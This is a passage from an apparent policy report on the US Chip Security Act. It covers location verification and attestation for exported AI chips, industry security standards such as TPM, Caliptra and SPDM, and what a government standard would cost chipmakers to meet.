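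The size of Commerce's staff will limit what it can do. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten full-time employees to carry out the committee's version of the bill, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write the rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Ten people could not also inspect data centres around the world, so BIS would probably leave most of the checks to companies and concentrate on the failures. CBO also estimates that the bill's private-sector mandate would cost less than $214 million a year, but that figure covers only supplying information to Commerce, not building the mechanisms.

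### Objections to the bill

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip industry's trade body, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". It is fair to call location checks untested on millions of chips, but the claim that the mandates may be infeasible is much harder to defend. Audits and inventories are ordinary compliance work, and Commerce could not require in its first rule any technique that was infeasible at enactment.

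Foster has said that Nvidia privately called the measures doable. His account deserves some caution because he is a sponsor of the bill and is describing private remarks, but it is consistent with Nvidia's public comment that a software version was technically feasible. Nvidia will find it hard to argue that no workable mechanism exists now that it has made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for overseas neoclouds.

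Security specialists also worry that attackers could exploit the mechanism. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, written about the 2025 text, points out that American and allied customers use the same chips as everyone else. An attacker who found a flaw might learn the location of chips in military or other sensitive systems or, in the worst case, could disable the chips. The article cites the bill's planned study of ways to change the functionality of illegally acquired chips.

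Congress has addressed part of this concern. The June amendment drops that study and requires Commerce to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it develops the enhanced mechanisms. Exempting chips in the United States helps less, because a company that sells one design worldwide may ship the same firmware everywhere. A chipmaker could reduce the risk by leaving the location function off by default and letting outside researchers test it. Audits avoid the risk altogether but are easier to cheat.

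Rehman complains that the bill moves too slowly. If smuggling continues at close to the rate Epoch estimated, many chips could be smuggled during another year without a requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, blames the longer deadlines on industry pressure but says this is an assumption. The deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner.

A 180-day deadline would leave little time to test location checks on a large fleet or consult the companies that must build them, and a rushed specification is more likely to need changing. A year still seems generous for basic checks that already work in firmware. The longer timetable for anti-tamper hardware is easier to justify, because the technology is less mature.

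### Where the bill stands

The Chip Security Act is not yet law. Its supporters have attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which Eastland notes has passed every year for the last half century. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to chips abroad, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to limit exports of chipmaking equipment.

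On 14 July 2026 news broke that the three bills would be in the manager's amendment, a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill. *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, by Rocco of the advocacy group ARI, welcomed the decision. All three bills faced significant opposition in the technology industry, according to a news item reproduced in *Tech* (2026) by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. Also on 14 July, a vote to begin Senate debate on the defence bill failed by 50 to 46 because Democrats objected to the military action involving Iran and to the level of spending, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206.

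The Nvidia scandal gave the measures new momentum. On 9 November the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said he would work to keep the Senate's chip provisions in the final bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had given technical advice on parts of the package without endorsing it. Its position mattered because in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, had got another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the defence bill.

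On 3 December 2026, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to include the three bills in the final package. Eastland cites people familiar with the talks, who said that this was the last approval the bills needed from congressional leaders, that the bills had undergone "minimal changes", and that Congress could publish the package within days. Both chambers must still pass it and the president must sign it before Commerce's one-year deadline starts to run.

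## The case for a shared industry standard before any mandate

If the Chip Security Act passes, the Commerce Department will have a year to decide which mechanisms it accepts. Chips take longer than that to design, so chipmakers must choose their controls before they know the rule. They could instead agree on a standard now and offer it to the government when the time comes. The main reason for doing so, the friction argument, has five premises:

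1. The government will probably require some control in exported AI chips.
2. Chipmakers working alone will build different designs.
3. A government standard will differ from at least some of those designs.
4. Changing a design late costs more than agreeing on one early.
5. The government will probably adopt a sound standard if one already exists.

If all five are true, an early agreement saves companies from redesigning their products and gives the government a working system sooner.

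### How well the premises hold

Some legal requirement now looks likely. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes location verification as a key proposal for stronger export enforcement. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Senator Scott's approval greatly increased the odds that the bill will become law. But the bill would let Commerce accept audits or company statements, so a law is more likely than a technical requirement. Without a technical requirement, nobody would have to redesign anything, and a common standard would need other benefits to justify it, such as letting a cloud company check Nvidia and AMD chips with the same software.

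Chipmakers will probably build different controls if left alone. O'Gara and colleagues list the variety of chip designs and network layouts among the open problems for hardware controls. Even Nvidia's attestation check runs on its Blackwell chips but not on its older Hopper ones. The case for a shared standard would be weaker if everyone used Nvidia's design. The government would still have to accept that design or make Nvidia change it, but it could settle this with Nvidia alone, so an industry committee would add little.

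The claim that a government standard will clash with existing designs is the most doubtful of the five, at least for location checks. Several different designs can meet the same performance standard, whereas a rule that picks one design forces companies with incompatible ones to change. The first stage of the Chip Security Act is mostly a performance standard, and if Commerce keeps it that way, companies can keep their separate systems. A clash is more likely over tamper resistance. Regulators cannot easily express in one number how hard a chip should be to attack, so they may prescribe particular keys, enclosures or laboratory tests.

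The cost of a late change depends on whether it affects software or hardware. CNAS cites an estimate that a location check made entirely in software would take less than $1 million to implement, so companies could wait for Commerce's rule and lose little. Waiting matters more for hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) shows why with FlexHEG, a proposal to give AI chips a tamper-proof enclosure and a second processor that checks compliance with agreed rules. Chipmakers would mostly have to build it into new chips, while older chips would keep running for years with limited guarantees or none. Every generation that ships before companies agree on a design adds to the number of these older chips.

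The last premise fits the general US policy of using private standards where they exist, but officials will adopt one only if it solves their problem. Chipmakers might agree on a standard that protects customers' models from outsiders, since customers pay for that. The Commerce Department could then reject it because it doesn't withstand attacks by a chip's owner with a laboratory. The companies would have paid to agree on a design that they all had to change, although one correction might serve all of them. Government engineers could reduce this risk by helping to write the standard and specifying the attacks it must withstand.

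### Who argues for common standards

CNAS comes closest to making the friction argument. It recommends that NIST work with industry, the National Semiconductor Technology Center (a public-private research programme) and standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Together they would collect existing hardware security standards, find where these fall short for governance mechanisms, and fill the gaps. This would create "a common reference point to use in regulation" and align companies' security features. CNAS also warns that mechanisms rushed out without research and testing may force a choice between security and usability. The friction argument adds a comparison that CNAS does not make, between the cost of agreeing early and the cost of redesigning late, which gives chipmakers a reason to act before anyone compels them.

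Gomes writes mainly about open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, and sees hardware controls as a way to make them safer. Gomes thinks the main obstacle is getting chipmakers to adopt these controls before a mandate exists. Chipmakers should want to, Gomes argues, because the alternative is a different set of demands from each government, and "a multilateral standard is preferable to multiple compliance lines".

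The evidence for that prediction is weak. Gomes points out that 42 US states introduced AI bills in 2025, but fewer than 10% of the bills became law, and the bills concerned AI in general, so they do not show that chipmakers will face conflicting hardware rules. Gomes also compares the proposal to the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose standards nearly 200 countries have adopted. But governments run that organisation, and Gomes wants a similar international institution to oversee AI, so the comparison better supports a standard agreed between governments than one agreed between companies. Gomes does usefully complicate the friction argument by pointing out that a design that meets US requirements could conflict with a later EU or Japanese rule.

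In *Taking Standards Seriously*, a law article about AI in general, Mueller and Yoo (2025) go further and prefer private standards to regulation. They call such standards a "second-best" solution, imperfect but better than the realistic alternatives. They make the familiar points about industry's expertise and speed, and add that private standards cross borders more easily than laws. Most importantly, they argue, several standards can compete until users choose the best. For example, Wi-Fi beat Bluetooth as the usual way to connect devices to a local network because it was faster and had a longer range, although many people had expected Bluetooth to win.

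Mueller and Yoo want companies to be regulated mainly through private standards, while the government enforces their promises and polices anticompetitive conduct. The friction argument, by contrast, is based on the assumption that regulation is coming, so companies should prepare for it. The two positions also differ on timing, because an early agreement on one design would cut short the competition that Mueller and Yoo value.

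Mueller and Yoo's reasoning is less convincing for export controls than for most technology. People who bought Wi-Fi equipment could tell whether it worked, and they cared. A data centre operator that buys GPUs has no such interest in whether a location check catches smugglers, and a smuggler would prefer one that doesn't. They also doubt that performance standards suit AI, because its risks are hard to measure. But a regulator can test a figure for a chip's maximum distance from a server.

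### What could make chipmakers join

Export relief is probably the strongest incentive, since chipmakers rely heavily on foreign sales. When BIS tightened its chip controls in October 2023, it asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large models with dangerous capabilities. It said it could exempt products with such hardware from some of the controls. CNAS quotes this request and wants Commerce to go further by defining in advance which features would spare a chip from new restrictions. The request did not commit BIS to anything, and it concerned limits on training, which need much more development than location checks.

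Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a detailed scheme. Burga also co-wrote the CNAS paper, so the two are not independent. Under an export rule of January 2025, a company in a partly restricted country could import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s (about $42.5 million) a year without a licence. Burga would cut the limit to 200 (about $5 million) in countries where smuggling is a concern, such as Malaysia and Singapore, but keep the higher limit for chips with a new "High Security" certificate.

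To get the certificate, an exporter would have to show that it and BIS can regularly verify, for example every month, that a chip has not gone to a barred destination. Alternatively, it could show that the chip becomes much less useful for barred activities. In both cases the controls would have to be costly to defeat and either resist tampering or reveal it. Exporters would carry the burden of proof because BIS is short of staff, and BIS could withdraw a certificate if the controls turned out to be too weak.

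Burga cites as precedent a 2016 BIS rule that exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if the sender met strict encryption requirements. All the major US cloud companies now offer services that meet those requirements, and advertise that they do. The case shows that export relief can spread a security standard without a mandate, although encrypting data is much easier than protecting a chip from its owner.

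The scheme would need changes to work today. As Gomes notes, the government withdrew the January 2025 rule that May, so the import limits would need a new legal basis. The Chip Security Act would also weaken the incentive, because Commerce could not offer relief as a reward for including a basic mechanism that the law already required on every exported chip. It could still reward stronger protection, such as tamper-resistant hardware.

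Burga's scheme also rewards good controls whether or not companies share them. BIS would judge each design against general security goals, so Nvidia and AMD could both earn certificates with incompatible systems. Burga suggests a fast track for chips that use a mechanism BIS has already approved, which may remedy this. If BIS approved a shared standard, any company that adopted it could get its certificate sooner than a rival with its own design.

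Governments can also promote a standard through what they buy. *Standard Setting* (Vaidyanathan, Thapa and colleagues, 2023), a Harvard primer on how the chip industry agrees on standards, notes that when agencies require a standard in their purchases, they encourage its use elsewhere. Such requirements can also apply to the chips inside a product. A rule proposed in February 2026 would stop federal agencies from buying electronic products that contain chips from three named Chinese manufacturers, according to National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips*. It would cover even very small purchases and off-the-shelf goods. A similar rule could require AI chips to meet a shared security standard. Because it would directly affect only federal purchases, and smuggling involves chips sold abroad, it would help prevent smuggling only if chipmakers put the same features in every chip they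 make.

Liability protection is the weakest of the three incentives. Mueller and Yoo explain that a company accused of negligence or of selling a defective design can cite its compliance with a widely accepted standard as evidence that it took reasonable care, though a court need not accept this as decisive. That might help a chipmaker if an attacker exploited a flaw in a location feature to harm a customer. It would help less with smuggling, because the public bears the harm and no obvious victim would sue the chipmaker. Congress could strengthen the incentive by reducing penalties for export violations for companies that follow the standard. It would have to exclude sellers that ignored signs of diversion, or the protection would reward the deliberate ignorance that Mast accused Nvidia of.

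### Free-riding

Companies often join a standard because it improves their products. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe how AMD, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron developed High Bandwidth Memory, a fast type of stacked memory that Nvidia and others then adopted under licence. Every company that joined could make faster products. A location standard, by contrast, costs money and mostly benefits the public. Mueller and Yoo accept that companies may not voluntarily adopt a standard that offers them no immediate benefit. One chipmaker could stay out and sell to customers who dislike tracking, while another could join and do only the minimum.

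Mueller and Yoo reply that companies will often accept a strict standard to avoid a stricter law, citing empirical research on corporate environmental policy. They advise the government to keep the threat of a law credible by monitoring the industry and periodically considering whether to step in. Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for overseas neoclouds fits this pattern.

The friction argument also gives companies a selfish reason to adopt the shared standard. A chipmaker that ignores it may have to redesign its product when the government adopts it. This will persuade only companies that expect a mandate based on the shared standard, not those that expect to block the law or have their own design adopted. The threat of a mandate can therefore reduce free-riding, but ending it would take a mandate that binds every seller.

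### Nvidia's power over the standard

Nvidia may be able to set an industry standard without a committee's agreement. Mueller and Yoo cite its CUDA software, which developers use to program its GPUs, as one company's product that became the industry standard through wide use. Fleet Intelligence could become a standard the same way if Commerce accepted it as proof of compliance and customers came to expect it. Even inside a committee, a large company can push for requirements that cost its smaller rivals more, or for a design that relies on its own patents. It can also afford full-time staff to draft proposals and attend every meeting.

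If the government adopted Nvidia's design, most AI chips would already comply, so friction would not be a serious problem. But rivals would have to copy or license a system that Nvidia controls, and the Commerce Department would depend on information from the company whose sales it was checking.

The history of computer memory suggests that a powerful company does not always get its way. In the 1990s Intel backed RDRAM, a proprietary design from Rambus, as the next standard for personal computers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that royalties and licence fees made RDRAM expensive, and that the industry settled on a cheaper alternative that other manufacturers were already working on. Nvidia also accepted a specification, High Bandwidth Memory, that its rival AMD had helped to write. Neither case is entirely reassuring, because price and speed decided both, and buyers will not choose a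 location check for those reasons.

A good procedure for writing the standard would help more. The semiconductor industry often uses what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the promoter-adopter model, in which a few invited companies with large patent holdings write the specification and others adopt it. That suits memory chips but would be a poor basis for a law, because it can exclude smaller rivals and outside critics. An open body could require companies to disclose relevant patents and license them on fair terms before it approved a design. Mueller and Yoo also suggest requiring agreement within each group of participants, so that chipmakers could not outvote everyone else. Cloud companies and model developers have reasons to resist a design that ties them more closely to Nvidia.

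### Competition law

Competition law generally lets rivals agree on technical specifications, but it is much stricter about agreements on prices or customers. If Nvidia and AMD agreed on a common format for signed location reports, customers could check both companies' chips with one system, and the companies would still compete on price and performance. If they also agreed to stop supplying any customer that refused the check, they would probably catch more smugglers, but a customer could challenge the agreement in court as a joint refusal to sell.

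Companies can reduce the legal risk by writing the specification in an open standards body, publishing it, and leaving each seller to decide whom to supply. A voluntary standard can define how to verify a chip's location, but rivals cannot safely agree on how to punish customers who refuse verification.

### Delay

Chipmakers could use work on a standard as a reason to postpone legislation. Committees that seek consensus can take years, and Mueller and Yoo concede that adding participants slows them down. The industry's record gives some reason to suspect it would stall. The Semiconductor Industry Association questioned whether the bill's mandates were feasible, but Foster says that Nvidia, a member, had privately called them doable. Foster added that Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately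 Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Nvidia has also fought legislation directly. Eastland reports that Senator Banks accused the company of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to defeat his GAIN AI Act, which would have given US buyers priority in buying AI chips. That campaign did not concern technical standards, and no evidence here shows chipmakers using a standards committee to delay the Chip Security Act. But a company willing to lobby this hard might well use a committee that way if it could.

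The best protection is a deadline that does not depend on the committee, such as the bill's 210-day limit for Commerce to name the mechanisms it plans to propose. Commerce could use the industry's specification if a sound one were ready by then, and would otherwise write its own. Basic location checks do not need to wait for a perfect shared design. Burga generally prefers incentives because a blanket mandate might require immature technology, but still thinks that requiring these checks for all exported chips would be reasonable.

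The bill leaves tamper-resistant hardware to its second stage, so chipmakers have more time to agree on a common design. They could use the intervening years to develop it and have outsiders try to break it before building it into chips.

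## Open hardware security standards that chipmakers already share

Chipmakers that wanted to agree on a control before Commerce writes its rule could build on specifications that Nvidia, AMD, Intel and their largest customers already share. These cover a chip's identity, its start-up checks and the messages in which it reports its state. The companies wrote them to protect data centres from hackers, so the specifications include most of what attestation needs but little of what an export authority would want to do with the result.

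### The Trusted Platform Module

The oldest of these standards is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor that stores keys and a record of the software a computer has loaded. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, classes it as a hardware security module, a device built to keep cryptographic keys safe. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, publishes the specification, and the current generation, TPM 2.0, dates from 2014. A TPM is part of the server, not the AI chip. The TPM in Nvidia's DGX H100 server, for example, can attest to the host computer's software, but the GPUs need their own roots of trust.

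Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft began the work in 1999 as a voluntary project, and it soon caused public controversy. In 2002 Microsoft announced Palladium, a plan to run protected software on Windows with the help of such a chip. Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, called the idea "treacherous computing". He and other critics, including Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, feared that media and software companies would use attestation to turn away computers running programs the companies disliked, so owners would be paying for a chip that reported on them.

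Microsoft later dropped most of Palladium. The TPM survived, partly because owners could leave it switched off. A 2003 version also let a computer prove that it contained a genuine TPM without revealing which one.

Large buyers and Microsoft then made the TPM hard to avoid. In 2007 the US Defense Department told its agencies to buy new computers with a TPM, and in 2021 Microsoft made TPM 2.0 a requirement for Windows 11. Some governments were wary. Germany's federal cyber-security office warned in 2013 that Windows 8 combined with TPM 2.0 meant a loss of control for users, and China promoted its own alternative, the Trusted Cryptography Module.

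The critics' worst fears have mostly not come true. PCs use the TPM mainly to protect disk-encryption keys and sign-ins, although some online games now won't run on Windows 11 without one. The same objection would apply more strongly to an AI chip that reports its location, because the purpose of that feature is to report on the chip's owner. China's response to the TPM also suggests that some foreign buyers would want a domestic substitute.

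### Caliptra and SPDM

Caliptra puts the root of trust inside the processor. The working text of its specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, explains that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can defeat a separate security chip by tapping the wires that connect it to the rest of the machine. Tapping connections inside a processor is much harder.

Microsoft, Google and AMD announced the project in 2022, and Nvidia joined soon afterwards. According to SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, it seems to have begun because Microsoft and Google wanted different forms of root of trust. The two buyers and their suppliers agreed on one design, which spared the suppliers from building a separate one for each customer. A late government standard might cause similar friction.

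The CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, now hosts Caliptra's code, which any company can use for free. According to the group's presentation *Caliptra* (2025), the four founding companies decide major technical issues by a three-quarters vote. If each has one vote, Nvidia cannot force or block a change on its own. Anyone can contribute code or attend meetings, but no government agency or independent critic has a vote.

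In October, CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced version 2.1, which includes cryptography meant to withstand future quantum computers. Engineers were working on version 2.2 by August 2026.

There is little public evidence that AI chips already on sale contain Caliptra. Nvidia's H100 came out before Caliptra 1.0 and uses Nvidia's own root of trust. A Google engineer told Dark Reading, for *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon*, that Google was building Caliptra into its own chips and working with suppliers to include it in theirs, including GPUs. SemiAnalysis expected Google and Microsoft to demand it from every supplier of processors for their data centres.

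The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a common set of messages that server components use to identify themselves, report their measurements and open encrypted connections. DMTF, a not-for-profit industry association, publishes it, and Intel helped develop it. DMTF (2025) lists the Trusted Computing Group among its partner bodies. The newest version of SPDM found in DMTF's documents is 1.4.0, from the *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025).

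According to DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025), version 1.0 of SPDM covered measurements and attestation, 1.1 added secure sessions, 1.2 let a device accept new certificates, and 1.4 added quantum-resistant algorithms. Nvidia's H100 already uses SPDM for attestation and to set up its protected link with the host computer, so SPDM is more established in AI chips than Caliptra is. DMTF (2026) announced in March that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC had adopted version 1.3.1 as ISO/IEC 25706. A government outside the United States could now cite SPDM in a regulation without relying on a document from an American trade association.

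### One attestation, step by step

Suppose a GPU in a Malaysian data centre has a Caliptra root of trust and supports SPDM, and an auditor wants to know whether it is running approved firmware.

1. **A key fixed at manufacture.** The factory burns a random secret into one-time fuses on the chip. The chip derives a pair of identity keys from the secret and never reveals the private one. The manufacturer's certificate authority, the office that signs its digital certificates, then signs a certificate for the public key.

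2. **Measurement of the firmware.** At start-up, code in permanent memory computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the first piece of firmware before running it. The chip combines the fingerprint with its existing secret:

   new secret = HMAC(old secret, firmware fingerprint and security state)

HMAC is a one-way function that uses a secret key. The security state includes whether anyone has unlocked the chip for debugging. The chip derives a new key pair from the new secret, and the previous key signs a certificate that records the fingerprint. The first piece of firmware repeats the process for the next. Changing even one byte of the firmware produces a different key, so altered firmware cannot sign with the approved version's key.

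3. **A fresh challenge.** The auditor's server sends a random number that it has never used before.

4. **A signed reply.** The chip signs the number together with its measurements, and returns them with its certificates. The fresh number stops the operator from replaying an answer recorded before the firmware was changed.

5. **A check against reference values.** The auditor's server follows the certificates back to the manufacturer and checks the signature and the number. It then compares the measurements with reference values, the fingerprints that the approved firmware should produce. If they don't match, the GPU fails.

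All of this depends on the private key staying secret. Ruiloba Portilla points out that secure boot, by contrast, needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite. Even a genuine pass shows only that the GPU is running known firmware, which may still have security flaws.

### Where the shared part ends

Two chipmakers can follow the same specifications and still need separate systems to check their chips. An attestation specification from the Open Compute Project covers what a device should measure and when, but each company writes its own firmware and decides which measurements count as good.

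| Part of the check | What companies share | What each company controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | A common certificate standard, X.509 | The authority that signs, and extra fields in the certificate |
| Messages | SPDM | Additional messages of its own |
| Measurements | Guidance on what to measure | How it divides up and labels its firmware |
| Reference values | Common file formats | The values, and when to withdraw them |
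| Verification | Names for the roles of device and verifier | The service, and its rules for a pass |
| Telemetry (running data on the chip's condition) | Some server-management standards | Most readings, and the dashboard that shows them |

Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service compares a GPU's signed report with reference values that Nvidia publishes and returns a signed verdict. Customers can also run the check on their own machines with Nvidia's software, but they still rely on Nvidia's certificates and reference values. For AMD's EPYC server processors, which often sit alongside Nvidia GPUs, AMD's Key Distribution Service supplies each processor's certificate, and the customer does the rest of the verification. AMD also uses its own format for the processor's report.

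An auditor who checks a server with both kinds of chip must therefore handle two report formats and trust two certificate authorities. Software can hide much of the difference, and Intel sells a verification service that covers its own processors and Nvidia's GPUs. A common government format for these reports would probably not require new hardware.

Some of the gaps are narrowing. Cloud companies often want to add their own identity certificates to chips, alongside the manufacturer's. SPDM had no complete method for this, which forced "proprietary, per-vendor integrations", according to a talk by Google and AMD engineers listed by CHIPS Alliance (2026). The engineers' common method currently uses SPDM's vendor-defined messages, and they expect it to become part of the standard in version 1.5. The same programme included a panel on common management interfaces for AI servers, with speakers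 from Nvidia, AMD, Arm, Microsoft and Oracle.

### The Open Compute Project's security reviews

Attestation can confirm which firmware a chip runs, but someone still has to judge whether that firmware is secure. Cloud companies used to commission their own firmware audits, which Microsoft says usually gave assurance only to the company that commissioned them. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and the Open Compute Project launched the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) programme, in which approved outside firms review devices using a common method. AMD prototyped a short-form audit for its Instinct MI300X, a data-centre GPU.

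Three reviewers at the security firm NCC Group describe the review process in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025). The chipmaker hands over design documents, circuit diagrams and access to its engineers. The reviewer works out which attacks matter and examines the product at one of three levels. The first covers flaws in a single component, the second adds interactions between components, and the third adds resistance to physical attack. The chipmaker fixes what it can, and the reviewer tests again and writes a short report for publication.

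Reviews originally had no pass mark. The Open Compute Project partly addressed this in January 2026 with S.O.L.I.D., a set of security requirements for data-centre devices, including AI accelerators. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article promoting the test company Keysight's review service, says that S.O.L.I.D. makes rollback protection mandatory and names Caliptra as the preferred root of trust. Devices must also report firmware measurements through SPDM 1.5 or later. SPDM 1.5 still seemed to be in preparation in August 2026, so this requirement may predate the standard it depends on.

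S.O.L.I.D. allows a device to miss a requirement if the reviewer explains why it is secure anyway. That is sensible for a buyer who can read the explanation and decide, but an export rule would need somebody with the authority to accept or reject the explanation.

Buyers can make such reviews compulsory in practice, as they did with the TPM. Microsoft requires audits at least every 12 months for one kind of start-up software that it signs, according to *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, a sales page from the review firm IOActive.

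### What an export authority would still need

These standards have no common way to measure location. SPDM provides a challenge and a signed reply, which a landmark server could in principle time. But SPDM messages normally travel between parts of one server, so companies would have to agree on how to relay them over the internet. They would also have to agree on the details that the Chip Security Act leaves open, and limit how long a chip takes to sign, because each millisecond of processing adds 100 km to the maximum distance in the usual calculation. The IETF's draft format for recording a location does not settle any of these issues.

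An authority would also need an auditor it could rely on. Under S.A.F.E., nothing from a review becomes public unless the chipmaker asks, according to Kondziela and colleagues. A reviewer can refuse to issue the short report if the chipmaker withholds too much information, but it cannot publish the findings on its own. The reviews also cover a product and its firmware, not individual machines in use, so a GPU model could have an excellent review even while smugglers move thousands of units to Shanghai. Commerce could use the same approved firms, but it would have to set its own pass mark, receive the full findings and order checks on installed chips.

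Protection against the chip's owner is the hardest to add. Caliptra's threat model covers many physical attacks, including voltage glitches, electromagnetic interference and pouring liquid nitrogen over the chip. It excludes any attack that involves opening the chip's package, which a well-equipped laboratory can do. Even the attacks it covers are a serious concern for chips in general. Kondziela and colleagues say that in recent work they injected faults into a device's main processor and quickly showed that an attacker could plausibly bypass its secure boot.

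Ansari proposes tamper-evident hardware, modeled on nuclear safeguards, because he thinks perfect tamper resistance is the wrong goal. Inspectors could then detect interference even if they couldn't prevent it. Such hardware would be easier to build, but it would need inspectors, which the shared standards don't provide. He also notes that the designers of FlexHEG have recommended Caliptra as a possible base for FlexHEG's compliance processor, so Caliptra's limits need not rule it out as a component.

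Caliptra also gives owners powers that could hinder export enforcement. Its firmware needs a signature from the owner as well as the manufacturer, so an owner could hold up an update that added a location check. An authority could respond by treating outdated firmware as a failure. The owner can also create a new identity for the chip when it first goes into service, and CHIPS Alliance wants owners to rely less on the permanent one from the factory. The new identity protects an honest buyer if a thief copied the factory secret before delivery, but an agency tracking a chip through several resales would want a single identity that stays with the chip. The factory certificate could serve this purpose if the agency had a record of it and a right to ask for it.

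No shared rule sets out who may demand attestation evidence. A cloud company can agree by contract to provide it to a customer, but the specifications don't cover whether the US Commerce Department, a foreign government or the chipmaker may demand the same evidence, or how long they may keep it. Attestation can reveal which firmware a data centre has failed to update, which would help a hacker. Chipmakers could agree on a format that reveals only a pass or fail and the country where the chip is located, but governments would have to decide who receives it.

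## What a later government standard would cost to meet

Chipmakers' shared specifications don't cover location and give little protection against a chip's owner, so a government that wants to address either will have to add its own requirements. The cost of meeting them depends mainly on which part of the machine has to change. A company can replace a server's software remotely, but no one can add circuits to a finished chip.

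| Where the change falls | Example of a new requirement | Lead time | Main costs | Chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server software | A common format for location reports | Weeks to months | Programming and testing | Can comply |
| Firmware | Signed replies to independent landmark servers | Months | Programming, testing, getting owners to update | Can comply if the hardware has what the update needs |
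| Board or enclosure | A case that shows signs of tampering | One to three years | Parts, cooling, fitting | Some can comply |
| Silicon | Keys that a laboratory cannot extract | 18 months to 4 years to develop | Design, verification, new masks | Cannot comply |

Only the lead time for silicon is a published estimate. The others are rough judgements.

### Software and firmware

A location check is the cheapest control to change. The estimate of less than $1 million for a software version, which Ansari also cites, covers setting up the system and running it for several years. It assumed far fewer landmark servers than IAPS now thinks necessary, so the true cost could be several times higher, though still tiny for a large chipmaker. Alphabet already tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to protect them from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers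 in smuggling crackdown*. If the Commerce Department later asked for a different report format or set of landmarks, a company with a working system would mostly have to rewrite software.

Firmware changes are harder because secure boot rejects any firmware without the manufacturer's signature, so an export agency or a cloud company needs the chipmaker's cooperation to make them. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that several manufacturers supply the components around an AI chip, and some of these components also have programmable processors. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores, so there is plenty of hardware that could run code to enforce new rules.

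Testing probably costs more than writing the code. A faulty update could stop an expensive training run, and even rare errors would be frequent in a large data centre. If a check wrongly failed one chip in 100,000 each day, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about one false alarm a day. O'Gara and colleagues warn that customers will not accept controls that interrupt their work this way.

Some requirements cannot be met by updating a chip's firmware. An attacker with physical access to a chip can briefly disturb its power supply while secure boot checks a signature, causing the check to pass wrongly. Petrie and Aarne describe this as the most common physical attack on secure boot. Repeating the check several times helps, but an update cannot add a circuit to detect such glitches. Cryptography can create the same problem. Ansari notes that when a security feature relies on a cryptographic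 method built into the hardware, the owner has to replace the hardware once that method becomes obsolete. A government standard that required quantum-resistant signatures from the moment a chip starts up could therefore exclude older chips that would otherwise pass.

### Boards and enclosures

Companies can add some hardware without changing the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest several places to put FlexHEG's compliance processor in existing servers. One is the network card, which handles traffic between a server and the rest of the cluster. Amazon already replaces the network cards in its Nvidia NVL72 racks with its own, so the swap is practical. Another is the server's management module, which in many newer designs can be swapped without replacing the main board.

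Fitting the parts would take a lot of labour. An NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs in trays of four, so a site with 100,000 GPUs would have 25,000 trays to open. Added parts would also be less secure than a control inside the chip, because an owner can disconnect them or feed them false readings. Petrie and Aarne would enclose the equipment to prevent this.

Enclosures are the least settled part of the engineering. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four devices held the highest physical-security rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules, and all of them came from IBM or a small company called Private Machines. Those devices are security processors. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure must let out a lot of heat without giving an attacker a way in. The enclosure may also keep out the technicians who replace failed parts. A case designed only to show signs of tampering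 would be simpler, since it probably needs neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism, and data centres already have cameras that could be used to monitor it.

Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would consider a 1–2% rise in costs significant in ordinary circumstances, but might accept about 5% if regulations required it. For a $1 billion data centre, 1–2% is $10–20 million and 5% is $50 million. A first enclosure for AI chips could cost more than developers would tolerate. If companies had already installed one type of enclosure and a government then required another, they would have to pay for parts and labour twice.

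### New silicon

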